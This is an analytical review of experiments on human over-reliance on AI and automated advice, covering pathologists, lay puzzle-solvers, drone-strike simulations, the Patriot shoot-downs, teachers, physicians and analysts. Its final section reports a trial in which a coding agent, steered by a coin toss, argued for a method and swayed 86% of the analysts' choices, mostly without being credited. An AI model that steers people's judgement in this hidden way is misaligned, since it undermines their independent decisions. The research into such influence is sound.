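The AI made the specialists' estimates more accurate on average. Rosbach and colleagues also counted negative consultations, in which a specialist who had been right switched to agree with the AI and became wrong. They treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Specialists crossed that line to agree with the AI 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. The 38 negative consultations are about 7% of the 560 estimates made with AI, within the range of 6% to 11% from earlier medical studies.

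The 7% figure understates how often the AI misled specialists when it could, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong. If there were 100 cases in which the specialist was right when working alone and the AI was wrong, the specialists would have given in to the AI in 38% of them. With 200 such cases, the rate would be 19%.

But some of the 38 might have happened without any AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and a pathologist who says 24% one week may say 27% two weeks later. If the AI's estimate was also above 25%, that drift would count as a negative consultation. The experiment had no comparison group that repeated the images without AI, which would have shown how much drift to expect.

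Time pressure did not make negative consultations more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors in them larger, with the average rising from about 19 percentage points to 28. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference for significance because there were only 19 such cases with time pressure and 19 without. If the cases were independent, the spread reported within each group implies a standard error of about 6 points on the difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

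The stronger result is anchoring, the tendency for a final answer to stay close to a figure already seen. The weights in the table come from regressions that predict each final estimate from the specialist's first estimate and the AI's. Under the countdown, the weight on the AI's estimate rose to almost equal the weight on the specialist's own. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase.

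Both measures, however, have a weakness that may account for some of the increase. The reliance measure is the variant of the weight of advice that uses absolute distances, so it rises when an estimate moves in either direction. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, ignores an AI estimate of 60%, and then says 45% or 35%. She would score 0.25 or 0.17, although the AI had no influence on her. If hurrying made her estimates drift by 10 points instead of 5, she would score 0.50 or 0.25. In the regressions, a hurried first estimate predicts her second one less well, so the regression gives it less weight and shifts some of that weight to the AI's estimate, which is often near the true figure that she is also trying to judge.

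The specialists also seem to have been selective, since the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own and 0.30 when it was further away. More experienced specialists relied on it less, with the reliance measure falling by 0.06 for each step up the four experience categories, from under 5 years to over 15. Those who had been more confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less. But when specialists used the AI, their more confident answers were closer to the AI's.

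A countdown on each image is also an unusual form of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, so they can choose how long to spend on each one. A pathologist with forty slides left could spend ten seconds on each easy slide and two minutes on the one where she and the AI disagree.

### One experiment, three papers

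This experiment has been reported more than once, so it can be mistaken for several. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier, short account of it, with the same 38 negative consultations. It adds that, within those 38 cases, reliance on the AI was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it.

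*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly uses the same data, though it studies a different bias. Its subject is confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. It describes the same mix of 28 specialists, the same 20 images with the same countdown, and the same reliance figures as the short account. All three papers should therefore count as one experiment rather than as independent evidence.

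Rosbach and colleagues report that time pressure increased reliance on the AI but weakened confirmation bias. To measure the bias, they took cases where the specialist and the AI had erred in the same direction, and related how far the final estimate was from the AI's to how far apart the two had been at the start. The coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under the countdown. But a specialist who always moves a fixed share of the way towards the AI would produce this relationship too:

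remaining distance from the AI = (1 − weight on the AI) × starting distance

A coefficient of 0.65 then corresponds to a weight of 0.35 on the AI, and 0.56 to a weight of 0.44. The weaker confirmation bias may therefore be the same increase in reliance, measured in a different way. Rosbach and colleagues recognize that fixed weights could produce the coefficient, and ran another analysis to rule this out. It found that specialists whose initial estimates were wrong gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own than when it was far away. The researchers didn't run this analysis separately with and without the countdown, so it can't show how time pressure affected confirmation bias.

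### Lay people and "cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave lay people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered 9,593 questions.

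Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. People consulted it on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors.

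Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the reasoning. The 40-point accuracy gap between the right and wrong chatbot would arise if about four answers in ten matched whatever the chatbot gave and it had no effect on the rest. But accuracy doesn't measure how much scrutiny an answer received. Someone who read the chatbot's wrong answer carefully and found it convincing would score the same as someone who copied it at once.

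This is better evidence of over-trust than the bread-shop experiment because participants could have worked out the right answers themselves. The people most affected trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less, and scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems.

The second experiment added a 30-second limit, which Shaw and Nave expected to increase reliance on the chatbot by leaving less time for deliberate thought. Time pressure lowered people's accuracy when they worked alone, and the chatbot made up for some of the loss when it was correct. When it was wrong, it lowered accuracy with or without the limit. The third experiment paid people for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they were right, which may have weakened the effect but did not remove it.

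People therefore accepted the chatbot's wrong answers even without time pressure, on puzzles they could have solved with a pencil. The claim about experts is that reliance is worst under complexity or stress, and a high rate under pressure supports that only if the rate is lower without it. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave consider AI as influential in decisions today as intuition and deliberation. Three experiments with short puzzles can't establish that, least of all for professionals working on problems they have seen hundreds of times.

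### Bonuses, penalties and deadlines

Leaning on AI more is different from using it badly, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) measured the difference directly. Haduong and Smith paid 302 crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The AI was right on half of the 24 reviews.

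Participants could earn 50 cents for each correct answer. On a third of the reviews, they lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and on another third they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents. Some saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw highlighted words that had influenced that answer, or a justification written by ChatGPT, which had not produced the answer.

Haduong and Smith counted how often people who were wrong switched when the AI was right, and how often people who were right stood firm when the AI was wrong. In the group with ChatGPT's justifications, both rates fell significantly under the time limit, meaning people rejected more good advice and accepted more bad advice. Simply deferring more to the AI would have made them switch more often, not less. The group with highlighted words showed a smaller drop in both rates. When the researchers modelled all the data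 together, time pressure was associated with standing firm less often but had no clear effect on switching to correct advice.

Participants took about 20 seconds per review under the 30-second limit and about 30 seconds with no limit. They lost accuracy by rushing more than they needed to. Haduong and Smith had expected the threat of losing money to make people more careful. It also made them stick to their own answers less often in two of the three groups, by 6% in the group that saw no explanation and 8% in the group that saw ChatGPT's.

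The task limits how far this result applies to experts. People identify fake reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the participants could hardly tell when the AI was wrong. A penalty can make people think harder, but that helps only if thinking harder improves their judgment.

### The price of checking

A common explanation for these effects is that checking an AI's answer costs effort, and pressure raises the price. On this view, a check is worth making when:

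chance the AI is wrong × chance the check catches it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose an AI system screens prescriptions and is wrong on 5% of them. A pharmacist who checks its answers catches 80% of the errors, and each error she misses takes an hour to put right. A check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, so she should check if it takes one minute. If a queue forms and each minute of checking makes other people wait a total of three minutes, she should stop. She would then follow more wrong answers, but this would be over-trust only if she had misjudged one of the numbers or kept skipping checks after the queue had gone.

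*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) provides the best test of this idea, because participants with enough time could always check the AI's answer. Lay people chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens, each of which came with rules that led from its symptoms to the right medicine. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation immediately, and others had to give their own answer first.

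In an experiment with 316 people, those under time pressure over-relied on the AI more and answered faster when its recommendation came first than when they got the other kinds of help. People without time pressure showed no such difference. The explanation predicts this, because copying the recommendation was faster than working through the rules, and saving time mattered more to people who were short of it.

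An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once people had experienced the timer, they behaved much the same after it was removed, even though checking had become easier again. If professionals do the same, hospital staff may not start checking again when their workload falls after a busy period. In both experiments, people who over-relied more in the first half tended to do so in the second, so part of the difference in over-reliance is between people rather than situations.

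The pathology experiment fits the explanation less well. Reliance rose under the countdown, as expected, but negative consultations should also have become more common, and they didn't. There may have been too few to detect a change. Uncertainty works differently. Erratic demand for bread makes people less sure of their own answer, which is enough to make the AI's more attractive, even though checking takes no longer. The same may be true of hard photographs. More time would help people who are skipping checks, but not those who have no better answer to find.

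The effort of checking also doesn't determine what people do when they skip the check. In the alien task, when the AI's answer appeared first, accepting it was quickest. The hotel-review participants had already committed to their own answer, so keeping it was quickest. That could explain why some of them rejected good advice when they were rushed, but not why they also gave up correct answers. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research on time pressure is similarly mixed, with some studies finding more dependence on automation and others less. Differences in what people saw first may partly explain this. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, but few would remember their estimate for a particular image, so in practice the AI's figure came first for them too.

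## What happens when lives seem to be at stake?

A wrong answer in the experiments on hotel reviews and tissue samples could not have killed anyone. Researchers in California and Georgia made the stakes feel higher. One team asked people to fire missiles in a drone simulation, and the other filled a hallway with artificial smoke. Most participants in both experiments followed an unreliable robot. During a real war in 2003, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Several inquiries asked whether the crews had trusted the system too much.

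### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. Participants sent an imaginary armed drone to 12 sites, where they had to kill enemy fighters and spare civilians. Beforehand, they saw pictures of children and of the damage left by a drone strike. The researchers also told them that enemies who escaped would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice.

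At each site, the participant saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings, one after another, for 650 milliseconds each. Each was marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to remember the symbol, choose "enemy" or "ally", and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant chose again and gave a new confidence rating. After another comment from the robot, the participant fired a missile or withdrew, and never learned whether they had been right.

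The robot couldn't process the images. It agreed with the participant's first answer at half the sites and disagreed at the other half, regardless of whether that answer was correct. It had introduced itself as a machine programmed to analyse such images, but it had also said that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were the participant's.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
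| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Change in confidence, kept answer after agreement | +16 | +16 |
| Change in confidence, kept answer after disagreement | −9 | −8 |

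When the robot disagreed with a participant, it was right only if the participant had been wrong, which happened about 28% of the time in the laboratory. If the students' first answers were as accurate at the sites where the robot disagreed as at the others, they must have abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their correct ones (the negative consultations). They therefore had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to keep most of their correct answers.

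By the same arithmetic, people in the online experiment would have abandoned 70% of their correct answers and only 62% of their wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, that people were less likely to reverse a correct answer. Both can be true only if first answers were unusually accurate at the sites where the robot disagreed, so the fall to 41.3% calls for some caution. The university's summary, UC Merced's *Study* (2024), also makes the damage look larger than it was. It reports that final accuracy fell to about 50%, but that figure covers only the sites where the robot disagreed. Across all 12 sites, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%.

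The people who changed their answers to match the robot's were mostly unsure already. In the laboratory, students who changed an answer had rated their confidence in it at 49 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Their confidence was no higher after the change, at 48, so they followed the robot without being convinced that it was right. People became much more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was as meaningless as its disagreement.

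A human-like appearance made little difference. Students reversed their decisions about as often for a life-sized humanoid robot in the room as for a projection of it on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9% of the time for the animated humanoid, 68.9% for a box with cameras that talked in the same way, and 65.1% for the same box when it gave its verdicts as text. Conversation seems to have mattered slightly more than appearance. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, and those who saw a larger gap in the robot's favour reversed more often.

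This was over-trust, because random advice deserves no weight. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have worked out that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. But that was hard to work out. Suppose a participant thinks she is right 55% of the time, roughly what the confidence ratings imply, and expects the robot to be right 90% of the time. She should then expect to disagree with it at 46% of the sites:

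chance of disagreement = (0.55 × 0.10) + (0.45 × 0.90) = 0.46

That is between five and six of the 12 sites, and the robot disagreed at six. Its admission that it could err didn't help much either, because it didn't say how often. Participants mistakenly assumed that a machine built for the task would be good at it, and nothing in the experiment corrected that assumption.

The experiments had no low-stakes version, so they don't show that high stakes increased deference. They also had no human adviser, so participants might have deferred to a stranger just as often. Participants did seem to take the task seriously, since they said so afterwards and were less willing to reverse an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy". Their deference despite this is reason to doubt that people will scrutinize an AI's advice properly merely because a mistake would be terrible.

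The experiments test the claim about experts under opacity and uncertainty. Participants knew nothing about how the robot reached its verdicts and had only a fading memory of a photograph to compare them with. However, the participants had no relevant expertise. Holbrook and colleagues write that the task was not "particularly stressful" and call for research with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

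### A robot in the smoke

An older experiment, described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), came closer to a real emergency. Forty-two volunteers, most of them students, followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. They didn't know what the study was about. The researchers then filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them towards an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in, which had exit signs, was in another direction.

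Some volunteers had already seen the robot fail. It had led some of them into the wrong room and driven in circles. With others, it had stopped moving, and an experimenter had said it was broken.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 people in the main part of the experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. Of all 42 volunteers, including 16 in smaller variants of the experiment, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit, according to R&D World. Volunteers questioned the robot's directions only when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

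The researchers suspected that the robot had become an authority figure that people were more likely to trust when short of time. This explanation came from the researchers rather than the volunteers, and the team said it still hoped to learn why people had trusted the robot. The team's earlier simulations suggest that the emergency mattered, because they had no realistic emergency and people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. However, a simulation differs from a smoky hallway in more than the danger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fear.

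Following the robot may also have been sensible. The smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come through, so an exit at the back could have looked safer. Someone might expect an emergency robot to be able to locate a fire even if it is bad at finding meeting rooms. Volunteers who had just heard that the robot was broken had less reason to follow it.

The result is still striking because people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit and head for the entrance they know, as Georgia Tech notes. These volunteers gave up the familiar way out, though they had known it for only a few minutes. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a smoke alarm went off without warning and about 95% of participants followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. Neither experiment tested firefighters or anyone else who evacuates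 buildings for a living. In the 2016 experiment, a hidden researcher steered the robot, so the volunteers trusted a machine that only appeared to make its own decisions.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot crews were professionals who faced real danger. A Patriot battery has a radar that detects aircraft and missiles, a computer that classifies them by programmed criteria, and launchers that shoot them down. An operator must authorize firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

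Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on a Patriot missile crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The system sent an identification signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no response. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

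The Royal Air Force inquiry found many causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry also criticized firing doctrine and training, which taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at recognizing false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

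It is hard to call this automation bias in the strict sense, because the crew had little contrary evidence to ignore. The Tornado's silence fit the computer's classification. Waiting would have saved the airmen but might have killed the crew if the missile had been real. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

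The second shoot-down happened after commanders had become more cautious. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on the system for decades, describes it in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, apparently because they wanted a second look before it fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

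Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know that the batteries would fire or forgot under pressure. If so, the fatal mistake was about what the system would do next, and distrusting its classifications would not have been enough to prevent it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because it believed there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers that hindsight and says both crews did what they were trained to do.

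He does think that trust contributed to both accidents, but mainly the Army's trust. His earlier article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), describes his laboratory's assessment, which found two main causes. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to monitor the result, a job people do badly, and crews had relied on the automation too much. The assessment traced the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, and so avoided putting too much of the blame on the crews. The Army's own board criticized Patriot's developers and users for "blind faith in technology". Ding (2024), who studied the Patriot accidents alongside three other military cases, also argues that choices made during development by procurement officials and contractors were central, but does not exclude human error.

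The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, was more cautious and wrote that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. It blamed poor identification equipment, weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. It said this way of operating would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile.

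That ratio explains how crews could have good reason to trust the system in general and still be wrong to trust a particular alert. Patriot brought down a friendly aircraft on about one sortie in 20,000, but American batteries fired at only 11 targets, and two of those (18%) were friendly. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often that kind of alert is false, and training had not prepared the crew that shot down the Tornado to judge that.

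Patriot was also partly open to inspection. After the accidents, the Army began teaching operators how to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. It also added a control that requires explicit consent before the system fires.

These crews were trained professionals, but many may not have been experts. The Ministry of Defence calls the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained". Hawley writes that the Army had cut both training and the experience level of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War, and that their practice was mostly rote drills. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was too lethal to leave to crews trained to such a limited standard. The accidents therefore can't show whether veteran operators would have held their fire if they had seen the same symbol and had the same minute to decide.

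## Does professional expertise protect against wrong AI advice?

Three studies from 2026 gave experienced professionals AI advice and measured how far they followed it. Teachers raised an unfairly low mark by less when they believed an AI had given it. Physicians treated patients according to a false AI classification, although the recoveries they saw contradicted it. In the third study, a coin toss decided which of two methods an AI agent argued for, and the data analysts working with it usually chose that method.

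Expertise can mean three things here. Subject expertise is knowledge of the work, such as how to read a mammogram, and it lets someone notice that an answer is wrong. AI expertise is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, which gives a general reason for doubt. Tool expertise is knowledge of one particular system, such as its tendency to miss tumours near the edge of an image, so the user knows which answers to doubt. A radiologist with thirty years of subject expertise may have no tool expertise when the hospital installs a new system.

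### Teachers and the harsh mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, report an experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. About half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had. All the teachers then gave their own mark.

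The researchers measured how far that mark was from the fair one:

fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3, and one who counted the correct answers would have a gap of 0.

| Average fairness gap | Colleague's mark | AI's mark | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 |

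Goulas and colleagues report that the gap for harsh marks was 22% larger under the AI label, a difference of 0.30 points after adjustment for the teachers' subject, region and personal characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference is 0.10 to 0.50, so the label probably had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

For lenient marks, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The interval is wide (−0.63 to +0.41), so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But in an analysis of all the teachers together, the AI label widened the gap significantly more for harsh marks than for lenient ones.

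Most of the error had nothing to do with AI. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up more than four-fifths as far from the fair mark as those who thought an AI had. Teachers were also further from the fair mark when the 5 was too lenient, whoever had given it, perhaps because few like to cut a student's mark from 5 to 2. No group saw a mark without a source, so the extra 0.30 points under the AI label could mean that teachers deferred more to an AI or that they were quicker to overrule a colleague.

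Megalokonomou offers an explanation for the effect of harshness in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. When an AI is strict, she says, "people read that as competence", but they don't give a lenient AI the same credit. The evidence comes from ratings of the grader's ability and other qualities, which teachers gave after they had finished marking. Goulas and colleagues estimate that ability ratings account for 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh marks. An estimate like this multiplies two numbers:

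effect through ability = (change in rated ability under the AI label) × (change in the gap per extra point of rated ability)

The result was +0.22 points, but it does not support the explanation that teachers corrected the AI less because they thought it more able than a colleague. Goulas and colleagues also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, for both harsh and lenient marks. Given those ratings, the result can be positive only if teachers corrected a grader more when they thought it more able, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. The researchers call the analysis suggestive, partly because the ratings came after the marking. Why teachers let harsh AI marks stand more often is still unknown.

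The AI label made the biggest difference to how teachers corrected harsh marks among those under 51 (0.46 points), those with a master's degree or doctorate (0.44), humanities teachers (0.53) and those who rated their own technological skills highly (0.49). It made no clear difference among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science teachers and the less technically confident. These figures don't establish which teachers were least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark, although Monash Business School says it was the younger, more qualified and more confident ones. Each figure compares the two labels within a group, so a group would also get a large figure if it corrected colleagues' marks unusually well and the AI's no worse than other groups did.

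The reasons these groups differed are mostly guesswork. Goulas and colleagues suggest that humanities teachers are used to looser criteria and may give more weight to an outside opinion when a judgement is subjective. Teachers who find AI useful for planning lessons may assume that it marks well too. Younger teachers tend to be more at ease with technology, so the groups probably overlap, and several of these results may reflect a single difference. Age may not matter much, because the effect didn't vary with years of teaching, which normally rise with age. Some of the confidence intervals also overlap.

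On average, the teachers were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, scoring −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Yet the AI label made them correct harsh marks less. This is another case in which people's stated trust is a poor guide to their reliance.

Every teacher had enough subject expertise to add up the ticks on a checklist, so the experiment tested whether they would overrule a wrong mark they could easily recognize. They had a familiar alternative to the AI, counting the correct answers themselves, and were given no reasons for the AI's mark. The experiment therefore met three of the four conditions in the claim about experts, though no teacher had to choose between an AI and a colleague who disagreed with it. It did not meet the fourth, complexity or stress. The task was simple, and Goulas and colleagues say that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers rely on an AI more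 or make them think more independently.

### Physicians and the false classification

A teacher who saw one mark had no chance to learn how reliable the AI was. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave each physician 60 chances to learn this. They recruited 105 physicians online for one experiment and 118 for another, with an average of 13 and 11 years' experience. Each physician imagined using a drug still under development to treat patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the AI's label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

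The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70% for everyone. In the second, 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the drug was useless.

| | Experiment 1: "high" | Experiment 1: "low" | Experiment 2: "high" | Experiment 2: "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Chance of recovery if treated | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
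| Chance of recovery if untreated | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected recovery, whole group | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

To find out how well the drug worked, a physician had to compare treated patients with untreated ones who had the same label. The correct rating was the recovery rate of the treated patients minus that of the untreated ones, which was 70 − 20 = 50 in the first experiment and 70 − 70 = 0 in the second. Comparing treated patients across labels would have been a simpler way to expose the flaw in the classification, because those labeled "low" recovered just as often as those labeled "high".

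In the first experiment, physicians gave the drug to fewer "low" patients, so fewer of those patients recovered. Their own decisions had produced the difference, but a physician who kept only a rough count of recoveries would have expected to see about 48% in the "low" group and 65% in the other, and might have concluded that the AI was right. Withholding the drug also led to six or seven fewer recoveries for every 30 "low" patients.

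The second experiment had no such trap, because both groups recovered at the same rate whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the useless drug at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. A physician who treated patients at the average rates had about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients to compare. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of around 12 percentage points between their recovery rates, far too small to justify those ratings.

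The ratings for "high" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, which was also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have noticed how often treated patients got better without asking how often the others did. People also make this mistake when no AI is involved, and Vinas and colleagues call the result an illusion of causality. But the mistake can't explain why the physicians rated the drug about 20 points lower for "low" patients, who recovered just as often when treated. That difference came from the label, either directly or because physicians gave those patients fewer doses and so saw fewer of them recover after treatment.

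A physician who doubted the classification could have tested it by treating only half of each group. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three "high" patients untreated, too few to judge the drug's effect on that group. Researchers withhold promising drugs from some patients in trials to learn how well the drugs work, but doing so goes against a doctor's instincts. Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians with research training might do better, but did not test this.

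The researchers asked physicians to rate the AI's reliability only in the first experiment, where the average was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". The study therefore doesn't show that all 223 physicians judged the AI reliable. Neither the reliability ratings nor general attitudes to AI clearly predicted how much physicians let the labels guide their treatment.

It is also debatable whether the physicians over-trusted the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors learn to work within established classifications, that nobody's clinical knowledge covered an invented disease, and that the physicians did not know whether the AI had passed any tests. They may reasonably have assumed it had. That assumption would justify following the AI's labels at first, but less so after dozens of patients, and it can't justify rating a useless drug as effective.

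The same team had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, using a classification it did not attribute to AI. A label from a medical textbook might therefore have misled the physicians just as much, so the experiments do not show that AI was the problem. The similar results also suggest that medical training gave the physicians little protection, although neither experiment compared physicians directly with lay people.

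### Analysts and the coin toss

In October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic published *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls*, a randomized trial of the company's own coding agent, Claude Code. A coding agent is an AI system that can carry out long tasks, such as writing and running the code for a statistical analysis. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for an imaginary farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should expand the programme.

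The analysts first had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. One choice, described in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, the researchers secretly tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. They told the agent to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence went against it.

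The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, even if every analyst preferred to measure harvest per hectare, because a coin toss decided which option the agent favoured. On average, analysts therefore chose an option about 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative (86% against 14%). Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports rates of 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for how to weight the data, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to include.

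Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. These switches look like the negative consultations among the pathologists, but no analyst went from a right answer to a wrong one. A cooperative short of land would care most about harvest per hectare, and one short of money about harvest per unit of cost, so someone who hears a good argument for either can reasonably change their mind. The trial therefore shows that the agent influenced the analysts, but it can't show that they over-trusted it.

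Such influence still matters if defensible choices lead to different conclusions. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper about the many paths a data analysis can take, describes research by Bertran and colleagues in which AI analysts tested the same hypothesis on the same data. Their conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams, and changing the model or its assigned persona shifted the conclusions even when the methods were sound. When ten human teams have different leanings, some cancel out, but if all ten use an agent with the same leaning, it may make their results agree, and a reader could mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

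The analysts often didn't recognize or acknowledge that their reasons came from the agent. Mediafax reports that 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, but only 15% credited it. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52% thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced those who said it took the lead.

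The trial therefore tested a different kind of black box from the one at Tapestry, which gave no reasons. Claude Code gave many reasonable arguments for its side, but a coin flip had determined which side it took. An analyst could have checked every argument without discovering this.

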